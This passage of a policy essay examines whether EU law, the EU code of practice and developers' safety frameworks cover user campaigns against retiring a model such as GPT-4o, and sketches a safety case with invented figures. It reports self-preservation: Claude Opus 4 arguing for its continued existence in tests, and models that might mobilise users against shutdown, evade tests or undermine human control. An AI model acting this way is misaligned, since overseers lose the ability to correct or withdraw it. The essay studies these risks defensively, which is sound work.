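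It would be harder to show that the technique impaired a petitioner's decision to sign. According to the Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. Few of GPT-4o's petitioners can have known all of that, but ordinary ignorance is not enough. The technique itself must have substantially reduced the petitioner's ability to decide, and she must have signed because of it. Someone who wanted the model back for work would have signed anyway. Authorities would normally consider the average member of the affected group, although they can examine an individual case when the influence is highly personalised.

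Most campaigns would not meet the harm requirement, because the harms that the guidelines discuss are mainly physical, psychological, financial and economic, and signing a petition seldom causes any of these. The guidelines do not list a developer's loss of control over a model's retirement as a harm. However, the harm can fall on people other than the campaigners, so a campaign that kept a dangerous model in service might meet the requirement.

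| Condition | Campaign against an ordinary retirement | Campaign that delays an urgent withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| System on the market | Met | Met |
| Prohibited technique | Doubtful if the model was only warm | Met if, for example, the model convinced users that the danger was invented |
| Impaired decision | Not met for users who would have protested anyway | Probably met for users who believed this |
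| Significant harm | Rarely met | Met if the model injures people during the delay |

Even in the right-hand column, no one is hurt unless managers give in. The guidelines exclude harm from outside factors that a company could neither foresee nor control, but a company's own decision hardly fits that description. Still, because the injury depends on the managers' decision, its causal link to the chatbot's words would be weak. A regulator would probably find it easier to act against whatever made the model dangerous.

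The ban applies more directly to attachment. As an example of psychological harm, the European Commission describes a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. If a model's defenders were dependent on it in this way, the developer might be breaking the law by offering the model, whether or not anyone campaigned to keep it. The ban could therefore more easily give a developer a reason to retire a model than prohibit resistance to its retirement.

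Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm and an aim or effect of distorting behaviour, but not proof that the system impaired an informed decision. The ban could matter here because the #keep4o campaign describes GPT-4o as an aid for autistic and other neurodivergent people. But a regulator would have to show that the model exploited a disability, not merely that disabled people liked it. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under this provision, but the Commission notes that exploiting it may fall under Article 5(1)(a).

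The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so a laboratory can train a flattering model to study it. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A developer that compared two versions of a chatbot on its customers, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT before the April 2025 update, could not rely on the exemption.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is stricter in one respect, because it does not require significant harm. It prohibits misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision about a transaction. A chatbot that begged a subscriber not to cancel might fall under it. Signing a petition is not obviously a transaction, so this law too covers the commercial relationship better than the campaign against retirement.

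### The code of practice

The AI Act also requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks that come with highly capable models. The European Commission describes its code of practice for these developers as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, that they can use to show compliance. Developers who don't use the code must meet the Act's requirements another way.

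The code's definition of manipulation is closer to the narrow view than Article 5 is. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model helps bring about a "strategic distortion" of what people do or believe, whether the targets are large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The definition doesn't specify whose strategy this has to be. A political group using a chatbot for propaganda would fit, and so would a model that set out to win over its developer's managers. GPT-4o's users were a large population, but there is no evidence that any person or the model itself targeted them to prevent the model's retirement.

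User campaigns may fit better under another risk in the code, loss of control, which the European Commission defines as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition concerns a result. The code lists possible causes, including deception, power-seeking and misalignment with human values, but its wording allows for others. If customers' protests repeatedly prevented a developer from withdrawing a dangerous model, the developer would arguably have lost the ability to shut it down reliably.

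That reading is possible but strained. Every cause on the list concerns the model's own behaviour or abilities. In August 2025, OpenAI could also still have left GPT-4o switched off. A systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Users can become attached to much weaker models, so a developer could reasonably argue that attachment does not qualify.

Developers that sign the code must also look for risks beyond those listed in it. The European Commission gives public mental health as an example of what to consider, and lists a model's tendency to manipulate and its number of users among the possible sources of risk. A developer could include mass attachment in its assessment, but the code does not require this.

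The code also requires a developer to keep monitoring a model until it is retired from the market, so if users win the model another six months, the developer has to monitor it for six more months.

### Google's thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out capability thresholds at which the company would apply extra safeguards. Google published the current version, 3.1, on 17 April 2026. Google DeepMind still listed it as the newest edition on 23 September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026).

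Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches it if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to lead to severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory because research on the subject is at an early stage.

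The threshold measures ability, so a model can reach it without intending anything. But Google places it under misuse, which it defines as the risk that "threat actors" use a model's capabilities to cause harm, so the relevant intent is that of a malicious person. When Google DeepMind (2026) described its manipulation experiments that March, it again presented the threshold as a way to track capabilities that people could misuse.

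This choice affects the safeguards. Rijo reports that version 3.1 raised the recommended security for models that reach the manipulation threshold, to a level meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminal groups from stealing or altering the model's weights. This security doesn't prevent customers from growing attached to a model that Google itself runs. Google also argues against costlier security measures because, it says, harm from manipulation develops fairly slowly and society can defend itself. Attachment to GPT-4o did develop slowly, but users got OpenAI to change its decision within about a day of the model's withdrawal.

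Google has a separate threshold for models that might resist people on their own initiative. A model reaches it when its "instrumental reasoning abilities" give it enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google may still accept the risk if the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. This threshold corresponds closely to strategic intent, and a model that was lovable but lacked these abilities would not reach it.

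Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) follows the same division. It assesses harmful manipulation under the heading of misuse, and it assesses loss of control in a separate part. A campaign by sincere users on behalf of a model that has no plan fits neither category.

Google requires a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical threshold, including the threshold for manipulation. The safety case would have to show that safeguards keep the risk of misuse acceptable, but not that Google could withdraw the model over its users' objections. Google says it handles risks outside the framework through other safety practices, so it may still address users' dependence on a model.

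### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's main safety framework is even less relevant to this kind of influence. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI had removed persuasion from these categories and said it would address persuasion through other policies.

Another OpenAI measure is more relevant. In October 2025 the company said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, out of concern for people who become exclusively attached to a chatbot at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. Such a test needs no evidence of intent. But it looks for harm to the user, so a model could pass and still have millions of contented users who would fight its retirement.

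OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, deals with strategic intent more directly. The versions from autumn 2025 told models not to flatter users and not to pursue goals of their own, such as self-preservation or avoiding shutdown. A model that encouraged a petition in order to survive would violate this, but one that helped with a petition because a user asked would not, unless it also flattered the user.

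The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells Claude not to try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake. Under the constitution, whether reliance is acceptable depends partly on whether the user would endorse it on reflection, much as in Tarsney's definition. The constitution defines manipulation by process, as influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's rational agency. It also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to correct it or shut it down.

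Both documents guide how models behave. A model could follow them perfectly and still be so useful or pleasant that people protested its withdrawal, and neither document determines how the company would respond.

### The remaining gap

The table compares the rules on intent, harm and retirement. Only the first entry is a binding prohibition. The code is a voluntary way to meet binding duties, and the companies adopted the other documents themselves.

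| Rule | Whose intent does it require? | What harm does it count? | Does it cover pressure against retirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Nobody's, if the effect is distorting | Significant harm to any person or group | Only if a prohibited technique led to the pressure and the pressure to harm |
| EU code, harmful manipulation | Someone's strategy, but not specified whose | Large-scale or high-stakes distortion of beliefs or behaviour | Only if strategic |
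| EU code, loss of control | Nobody's, on the wording | Loss of reliable ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | Arguably |
| Google, harmful manipulation | A person misusing the model | Additional harm on a severe scale | Only if someone misuses the model to create it |
| Google, stealth and situational awareness | The model's, in effect | Significant harm from undermined human control | Only if the model acts strategically |
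| OpenAI, emotional reliance tests (2025) | Nobody's | Attachment that damages the user's life | No |
| OpenAI, Model Spec (2025) | The model's, for self-preservation | Pursuit of goals of its own, flattery | Only the model's part in it |
| Anthropic, constitution (2026) | Not always | Manipulation, unhealthy reliance, undermined oversight | Only the model's part in it |

These rules cover harmful dependence fairly well, and several cover models that deliberately resist shutdown. None clearly requires a developer to show that it would urgently withdraw a model when users sincerely objected and the model had not planned any resistance.

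In the first days after a fault appears, the developer may be the only one with evidence of the danger, and it will be deciding what to do under pressure from its own customers. Once a regulator with the power to order withdrawal knows that a model is dangerous enough, it can act however popular the model is, so some people would not call this a gap. The EU could cover the earlier period with a small change to the code that adds user opposition to the listed causes of loss of control. It would not have to call the users manipulated or the model strategic.

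## What a safety case covering both kinds of influence could show

A developer could address this gap without waiting for a new rule by arguing in its own safety case that it will withdraw a dangerous model in time even if users object. No developer appears to have published such an argument, so the outline below is hypothetical. It is based on a general method that Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed in *Safety Cases* (2024).

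In that method, a developer first describes everything it wants to deploy, including the people and procedures that keep the model safe. It lists the outcomes it must prevent and justifies its assumptions about how people will use the model. Then it divides the system into parts and argues that the parts are unlikely to cause those outcomes, alone or by interacting. The interactions matter most here, because an analyst who examined GPT-4o's warmth, its users' protest and the managers' response separately would have missed the risk of a reversal like the one in August 2025.

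### The top claim and its three branches

The top claim might be that, for the next twelve months, the developer can retire or change the model within 48 hours whenever safety requires it, regardless of how users respond to the model. Three claims support it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Who could collect it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intent:** the model does not seek to mobilise users | Its behaviour when its own or another chatbot's retirement is at stake; samples of real conversations | The developer; outside testers with early access | The model recognises the tests, or testers overlook polite advocacy |
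| **Mobilisation:** the model's dispositions do not lead more than a stated number of users to resist a safety withdrawal | Trials of warmer and plainer versions; surveys; protester counts from past retirements | The developer, which has the usage data; independent survey researchers | Attachment grows after the trial, or protest spreads from user to user |
| **Decision:** the developer withdraws the model on time under pressure, whatever caused the pressure | Written triggers, drills, shutdown tests on every platform, past withdrawals | An outside auditor, the board or a regulator | Managers decide that the fault is not urgent, or a partner company keeps serving the model |

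The decision claim would be enough by itself if anyone could establish it with certainty. Since nobody can, the other two claims help by limiting how often and how severely the developer's resolve is tested.

### Whether the model seeks defenders

A developer could try to show that its model lacks the skill to mobilise users. Clymer and colleagues describe the usual procedure for such an argument. A red team, playing the attacker, lists strategies that could cause the bad outcome and designs simpler tasks that any model capable of those strategies could do. If the model still fails these tasks after the developer trains it to attempt them, it probably lacks the skill. This argument is unlikely to work for mobilisation, because even a mediocre chatbot can suggest a petition, and GPT-4o won defenders largely by being pleasant.

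The developer therefore has to show that a model able to mobilise users does not try to. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, from November 2025, describes tests using fictional scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 faced replacement. The model argued for its continued existence, especially if its replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means and turned to misaligned behaviour only when the test left it no other option. Most people would consider it ethical to ask users for support, so a model could ask many users to write to the company and still pass a test that counted only blackmail or sabotage.

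A model's own statements about retirement are weak evidence. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an unfinished essay written on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to their retirement and newer ones much less so. That would support the intent claim if the newer models really had a weaker aim to stay in service. Starlight suspects that they have instead adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. Training may also have changed only how they talk about the subject. All three explanations fit the same interview answers, so the developer needs evidence of what its models do when users could help them stay in service.

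A strategic model may behave well whenever it recognises a test, so a developer today could honestly claim, at most, to have looked carefully and found no sign of strategic intent. The claim would be stronger if an outside auditor had also examined a random sample of real conversations from the weeks after a retirement notice.

### How much mobilisation to expect

The developer has to state its limit as a number of people, because managers respond to the size of a protest. Suppose, with invented figures, that managers would go ahead with a retirement despite as many as 30,000 protesters. With 100 million users, that is 0.03%. If the product grows to 300 million users, the limit falls to 0.01%, and the 0.03% rate that was tolerable at launch would produce 90,000 protesters.

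Establishing a rate this low requires a large sample. The developer could ask randomly chosen users whether they would campaign to keep the model if a serious fault forced its withdrawal. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.03%, the developer would need about 10,000 answers if none were yes, or about 15,800 if one was.

Even then, the survey might mislead. Many people who say they would campaign never do, and others join only after they see friends protesting. Clymer and colleagues call a difference between test conditions and real use a "distribution shift". Here, people answer surveys alone but protest together. Attachment also takes months to form, so the developer would have to repeat the survey for as long as the model is in service. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds and revoke their approval if it doesn't.

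If the expected protest exceeds the limit, the developer could make the model less flattering or prepare a better replacement. It could also reduce protest by making the model less useful or by obstructing users who want to organise, but a safety case should rule out both because they would harm users who have done nothing wrong. People who cannot complain openly may also stop reporting faults.

### Whether the decision would hold

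The developer has to show that it can switch the model off everywhere before anyone tests whether the managers would. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists retirement dates for the platforms that Anthropic operates, but Amazon and Google set their own dates for Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud's service. Anthropic may have contracts that let it make a partner stop offering the model in an emergency, and a safety case would have to cite them. OpenAI also retired GPT-4o in stages, and some organisations kept it in custom GPTs for seven weeks longer. That is reasonable for a planned retirement, but in an urgent one the developer has to cut off all access at once.

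The managers are harder to test. A developer can publicly promise to withdraw a model under stated conditions, such as a confirmed rate of dangerous replies above a set limit, and can give the decision to someone who is not responsible for revenue. Managers under pressure would be more likely to decide that the fault was less serious than it first seemed, and that the promise did not apply, than to break the promise openly. The conditions therefore have to be measurable, and someone outside the product team has to measure them.

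The rule should still allow the developer to reverse a withdrawal because of new evidence about the danger, but not because of the number of complaints. Users may know something that the safety team has missed, for example that a screenshot of a dangerous reply was faked.

Drills could show whether staff follow these rules. An auditor would give managers a realistic fault report, followed by many complaints and a call from an important customer. A red team would write the most persuasive appeals it could, with help from a capable model, and direct some of them at particular managers. Dassanayake and colleagues propose a related measure for employees who work with a model that might manipulate them. In this measure, which they call fortification, the company strengthens its human and technical defences against manipulation. Drills have a weakness, because managers who suspect an exercise may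 assume that no revenue is at stake.

Past withdrawals provide little evidence that a developer could retire a model urgently against strong user opposition. OpenAI reversed its first withdrawal of GPT-4o and completed the second. It also quickly rolled back an update in April 2025, but its most vocal users already disliked that update. Excluding Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic kept available in other ways, Anthropic's list shows seven models that left its API in 2026 and no reversals. None of those seven withdrawals is known to have been both urgent and strongly opposed. Even if all of them had been, seven successes in a row would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 35%.

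### Why the decision claim needs no verdict on intent

Clymer and colleagues make control arguments, which rely on safeguards, conservative by assuming that some models and users will pursue the best strategy available to them. The decision claim can work the same way. Let *s* be the chance that the model is strategic, *a* the chance of a late withdrawal if the pressure is deliberate, and *b* the chance if it is unplanned. Then

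chance of a late withdrawal = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

This is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the larger of *a* and *b*. As an invented example, suppose the safety case allows a 5% chance of a late withdrawal, and drills give estimates of 4% for *a* and 1% for *b*. The overall chance is then between 1% and 4%, whatever anyone believes about the model's aims, so the claim holds because the chance is below 5%.

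Now suppose that the developer rehearsed only ordinary complaints, and that its managers would give way to deliberate pressure 20% of the time. The overall chance stays within 5% only if *s* is below about 21%, so the developer has to judge the model's intent after all. A developer can avoid that judgement only if its safeguards hold against both a model that plans and a crowd of sincere users. It would still want to know the cause after a withdrawal, to decide what to fix in the next model.

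### A calculation with invented numbers

Developers can attach a probability to each claim in a safety case and combine them into an overall estimate. For delayed withdrawal, it helps to separate the chance that users mobilise from the chance that they cause a delay:

expected harm per year = *U* × *M* × *D* × *T* × *H*

| Input | Invented value |
|---|---|
| *U*: chance per year that safety requires urgent retirement | 4% |
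| *M*: chance of strong mobilisation if that happens | 50% |
| *D*: chance that strong mobilisation causes a delay | 30% |
| *T*: length of the delay | 2 months |
| *H*: harm per month of delay | 100 serious injuries |

The result is 1.2 serious injuries per year. Evidence for the intent and mobilisation claims would lower *M*, and evidence for the decision claim would lower *D*.

Whether 1.2 is a lot depends on what else the safety case covers. Suppose the whole case allows ten serious injuries a year, and the developer includes every hazard that accounts for at least 5% of that total, or 0.5 injuries. The next table varies *M* and holds the other inputs fixed.

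| Chance of strong mobilisation | Expected injuries per year | Include the hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (for example, a translation tool) | 0.02 | No |
| 10% | 0.24 | No |
| 21% | 0.50 | Yes, barely |
| 50% | 1.20 | Yes |
| 80% (for example, a companion chatbot) | 1.92 | Yes |

The developer has to estimate *M* for the emergency, because the fault and the protest may have a common cause. On average, perhaps only 20% of the model's retirements would provoke strong mobilisation, which gives 0.48 injuries and would exclude the hazard. But if the dangerous fault is extreme flattery, the people most exposed to it may also be the model's most devoted defenders, and *M* might be 50% in the emergency. A strategic model would also raise *M*, since it would try hardest to mobilise users when its removal was urgent.

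A hazard should stay in the safety case if only a safeguard keeps its expected harm below the cut-off. If drills convinced an auditor that *D* was only 5%, the expected harm would fall to 0.2 injuries, which is below the cut-off, but it would stay that low only as long as the drills worked. If the case left the hazard out, the company could later cancel the drills without weakening any written claim. The translation tool can be left out because its expected harm is low without any special safeguard.

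The average also doesn't show how severe the rare case would be. Here, an expected 1.2 injuries means a 0.6% chance of 200 injuries and a 99.4% chance of none. Clymer and colleagues recommend setting a lower maximum probability for more severe outcomes, so an evaluator could reasonably include a hazard even if its average was under the cut-off.

### What developers have tried or promised

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its public models, and of later models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences about future models, though it did not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers were generally neutral about its retirement but included a request for more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then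 published a support page for them. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi called these excellent first steps that went beyond anything other developers had done, and thought the main remaining task was to preserve some access to old models.

Storing the weights considerably strengthens the decision claim, even though it gives users no access today. Managers can withdraw a model on early, uncertain evidence if they know they can bring it back after a false alarm. The possibility of return also gives campaigners a reason to keep asking for it. That drawback seems acceptable, since a developer that deleted the weights would probably hesitate longer before each withdrawal.

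Anthropic did more for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use the model, developers can request API access to it, and Anthropic publishes essays that the model writes. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users loved it. The company did not commit to doing the same for all future models, because the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

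This arrangement gives users most of what GPT-4o's defenders wanted, without a campaign. Its value for the decision claim is mixed, because users have less to protest about but can still use a "retired" model. If Opus 3 turned out to have a serious fault, Anthropic would have to withdraw it again from the people who care about it most.

Notice periods mainly help people who need to move their work. OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for public models, and gave exactly that when it announced on 23 November 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 would leave the API on 22 January. When Microsoft launches a generally available model, it sets a retirement date 18 months later, so customers know from the start that the model is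 temporary.

The decision claim depends on the exceptions to these notice periods. OpenAI can retire a model faster for safety or compliance reasons, and Microsoft reserves the right to an emergency retirement over compliance or security problems. Anthropic's page gives the 60-day minimum without an exception, although its contracts may contain one. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* also promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases. The current version omits this, which is probably an improvement, since customers could have used the promise to argue during an emergency about what was reasonable.

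OpenAI's personality settings, which cover warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use, let users carry some of a model's style over to its successor. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* says that background from earlier conversations can also carry over to newer models, and directs people struggling with a change to crisis support. The settings make a particular model easier to withdraw, but they would help much less if the warmth itself proved dangerous, because OpenAI would then have to remove the warmth from every model at once.

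Withdrawing a model only from minors would give adults less reason to protest. OpenAI could do this with the software it has introduced in most markets to estimate whether a user is under 18. Such a withdrawal would not be enough if the fault also endangered adults.

| Measure | What users get | Effect on the decision claim |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | A possible return, but no access now | Helps, because managers can correct a false alarm |
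| Access after retirement | Continued use | Mixed, with less protest but another route to close |
| Notice periods | Time to move work and adjust | Help if there is a clear exception for emergencies |
| Personality settings and carried-over context | Part of the old style in a new model | Help, unless warmth itself is the fault |
| Withdrawal from minors only | Continued use for adults | Helps if age estimates are reliable and adults are not at risk |
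| Public release of weights, as campaigners ask | Permanent access | Defeats it, because nobody can recall the copies |

None of the promises in the table commits a developer to uphold an urgent withdrawal when users object. Such a commitment would place little burden on the developer until users objected to an urgent withdrawal.

### The objection that this overloads safety cases

Safety cases for AI usually concern catastrophes, which Clymer and colleagues define as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. If developers also have to write about lonely users and short notice of a model's retirement, reviewers may have less time for catastrophic risks. Laws and regulators already cover refunds, notice periods and misleading advertising.

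A developer can limit the case by including a claim only if another part of the argument depends on it. If the case relies on withdrawing the model as a fallback, it has to address whether managers would withdraw it. Clymer and colleagues include procedures for changing the scope of deployment in their description of the system. Users' distress is then relevant to the case only as a possible cause of delay. Distress that doesn't delay withdrawal still matters, but it belongs in product testing and consumer law.

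This rule excludes the hazard from some safety cases. If a developer can show that its model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, its safety case does not depend on being able to withdraw the model. GPT-4o might have met this standard, given OpenAI's low risk ratings for it in 2024, so a case about catastrophes alone could have left out user campaigns. A case that also covered serious harm to individual users would have had to include them. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that others might use the term "safety case" for risks that are not catastrophic, such as harmful bias. Critics who say that GPT-4o's popularity had no place in a catastrophe-focused case are therefore probably right, but their argument will not hold for a more capable model whose safety depends on monitoring and withdrawal.

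### The objection that developers could use it against critics

A developer could also misuse a safety case that lists user mobilisation as a hazard. It could dismiss any petition as evidence that the model has undue influence over its users, refuse to explain a retirement on the ground that explanations encourage protest, or search private conversations for likely organisers.

A developer cannot use the decision claim as an excuse for this, because the claim does not depend on the users' state of mind. To justify an urgent withdrawal, the developer has to show that the model is dangerous, whether the objectors are lonely, deluded or sensible. The mobilisation claim is more open to abuse because it requires data about users' attachment. An auditor could require the developer to collect those data only as totals and never use them to answer criticism.

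Outsiders could also argue against the developer's case. Clymer and colleagues recommend that evaluators review a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. A similar procedure could follow each urgent withdrawal. The developer would have to give its evidence to an independent reviewer within, say, 30 days, and user representatives could argue that the danger was exaggerated or that a smaller change would have been enough. The model would stay off during the review, so the review would not delay the withdrawal. If the reviewer agreed with the users, the developer would restore the model.

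These protections fail if the developer can call any convenient retirement a safety measure. OpenAI did not explain why it halved its minimum notice for GPT-4o's last general-purpose API snapshots, and someone complained on its community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". Customers could not tell whether OpenAI had used its exception for safety and compliance or broken its own rule. If a developer leaves that unclear in routine retirements, users will have less reason to believe it when it cites safety in an emergency.
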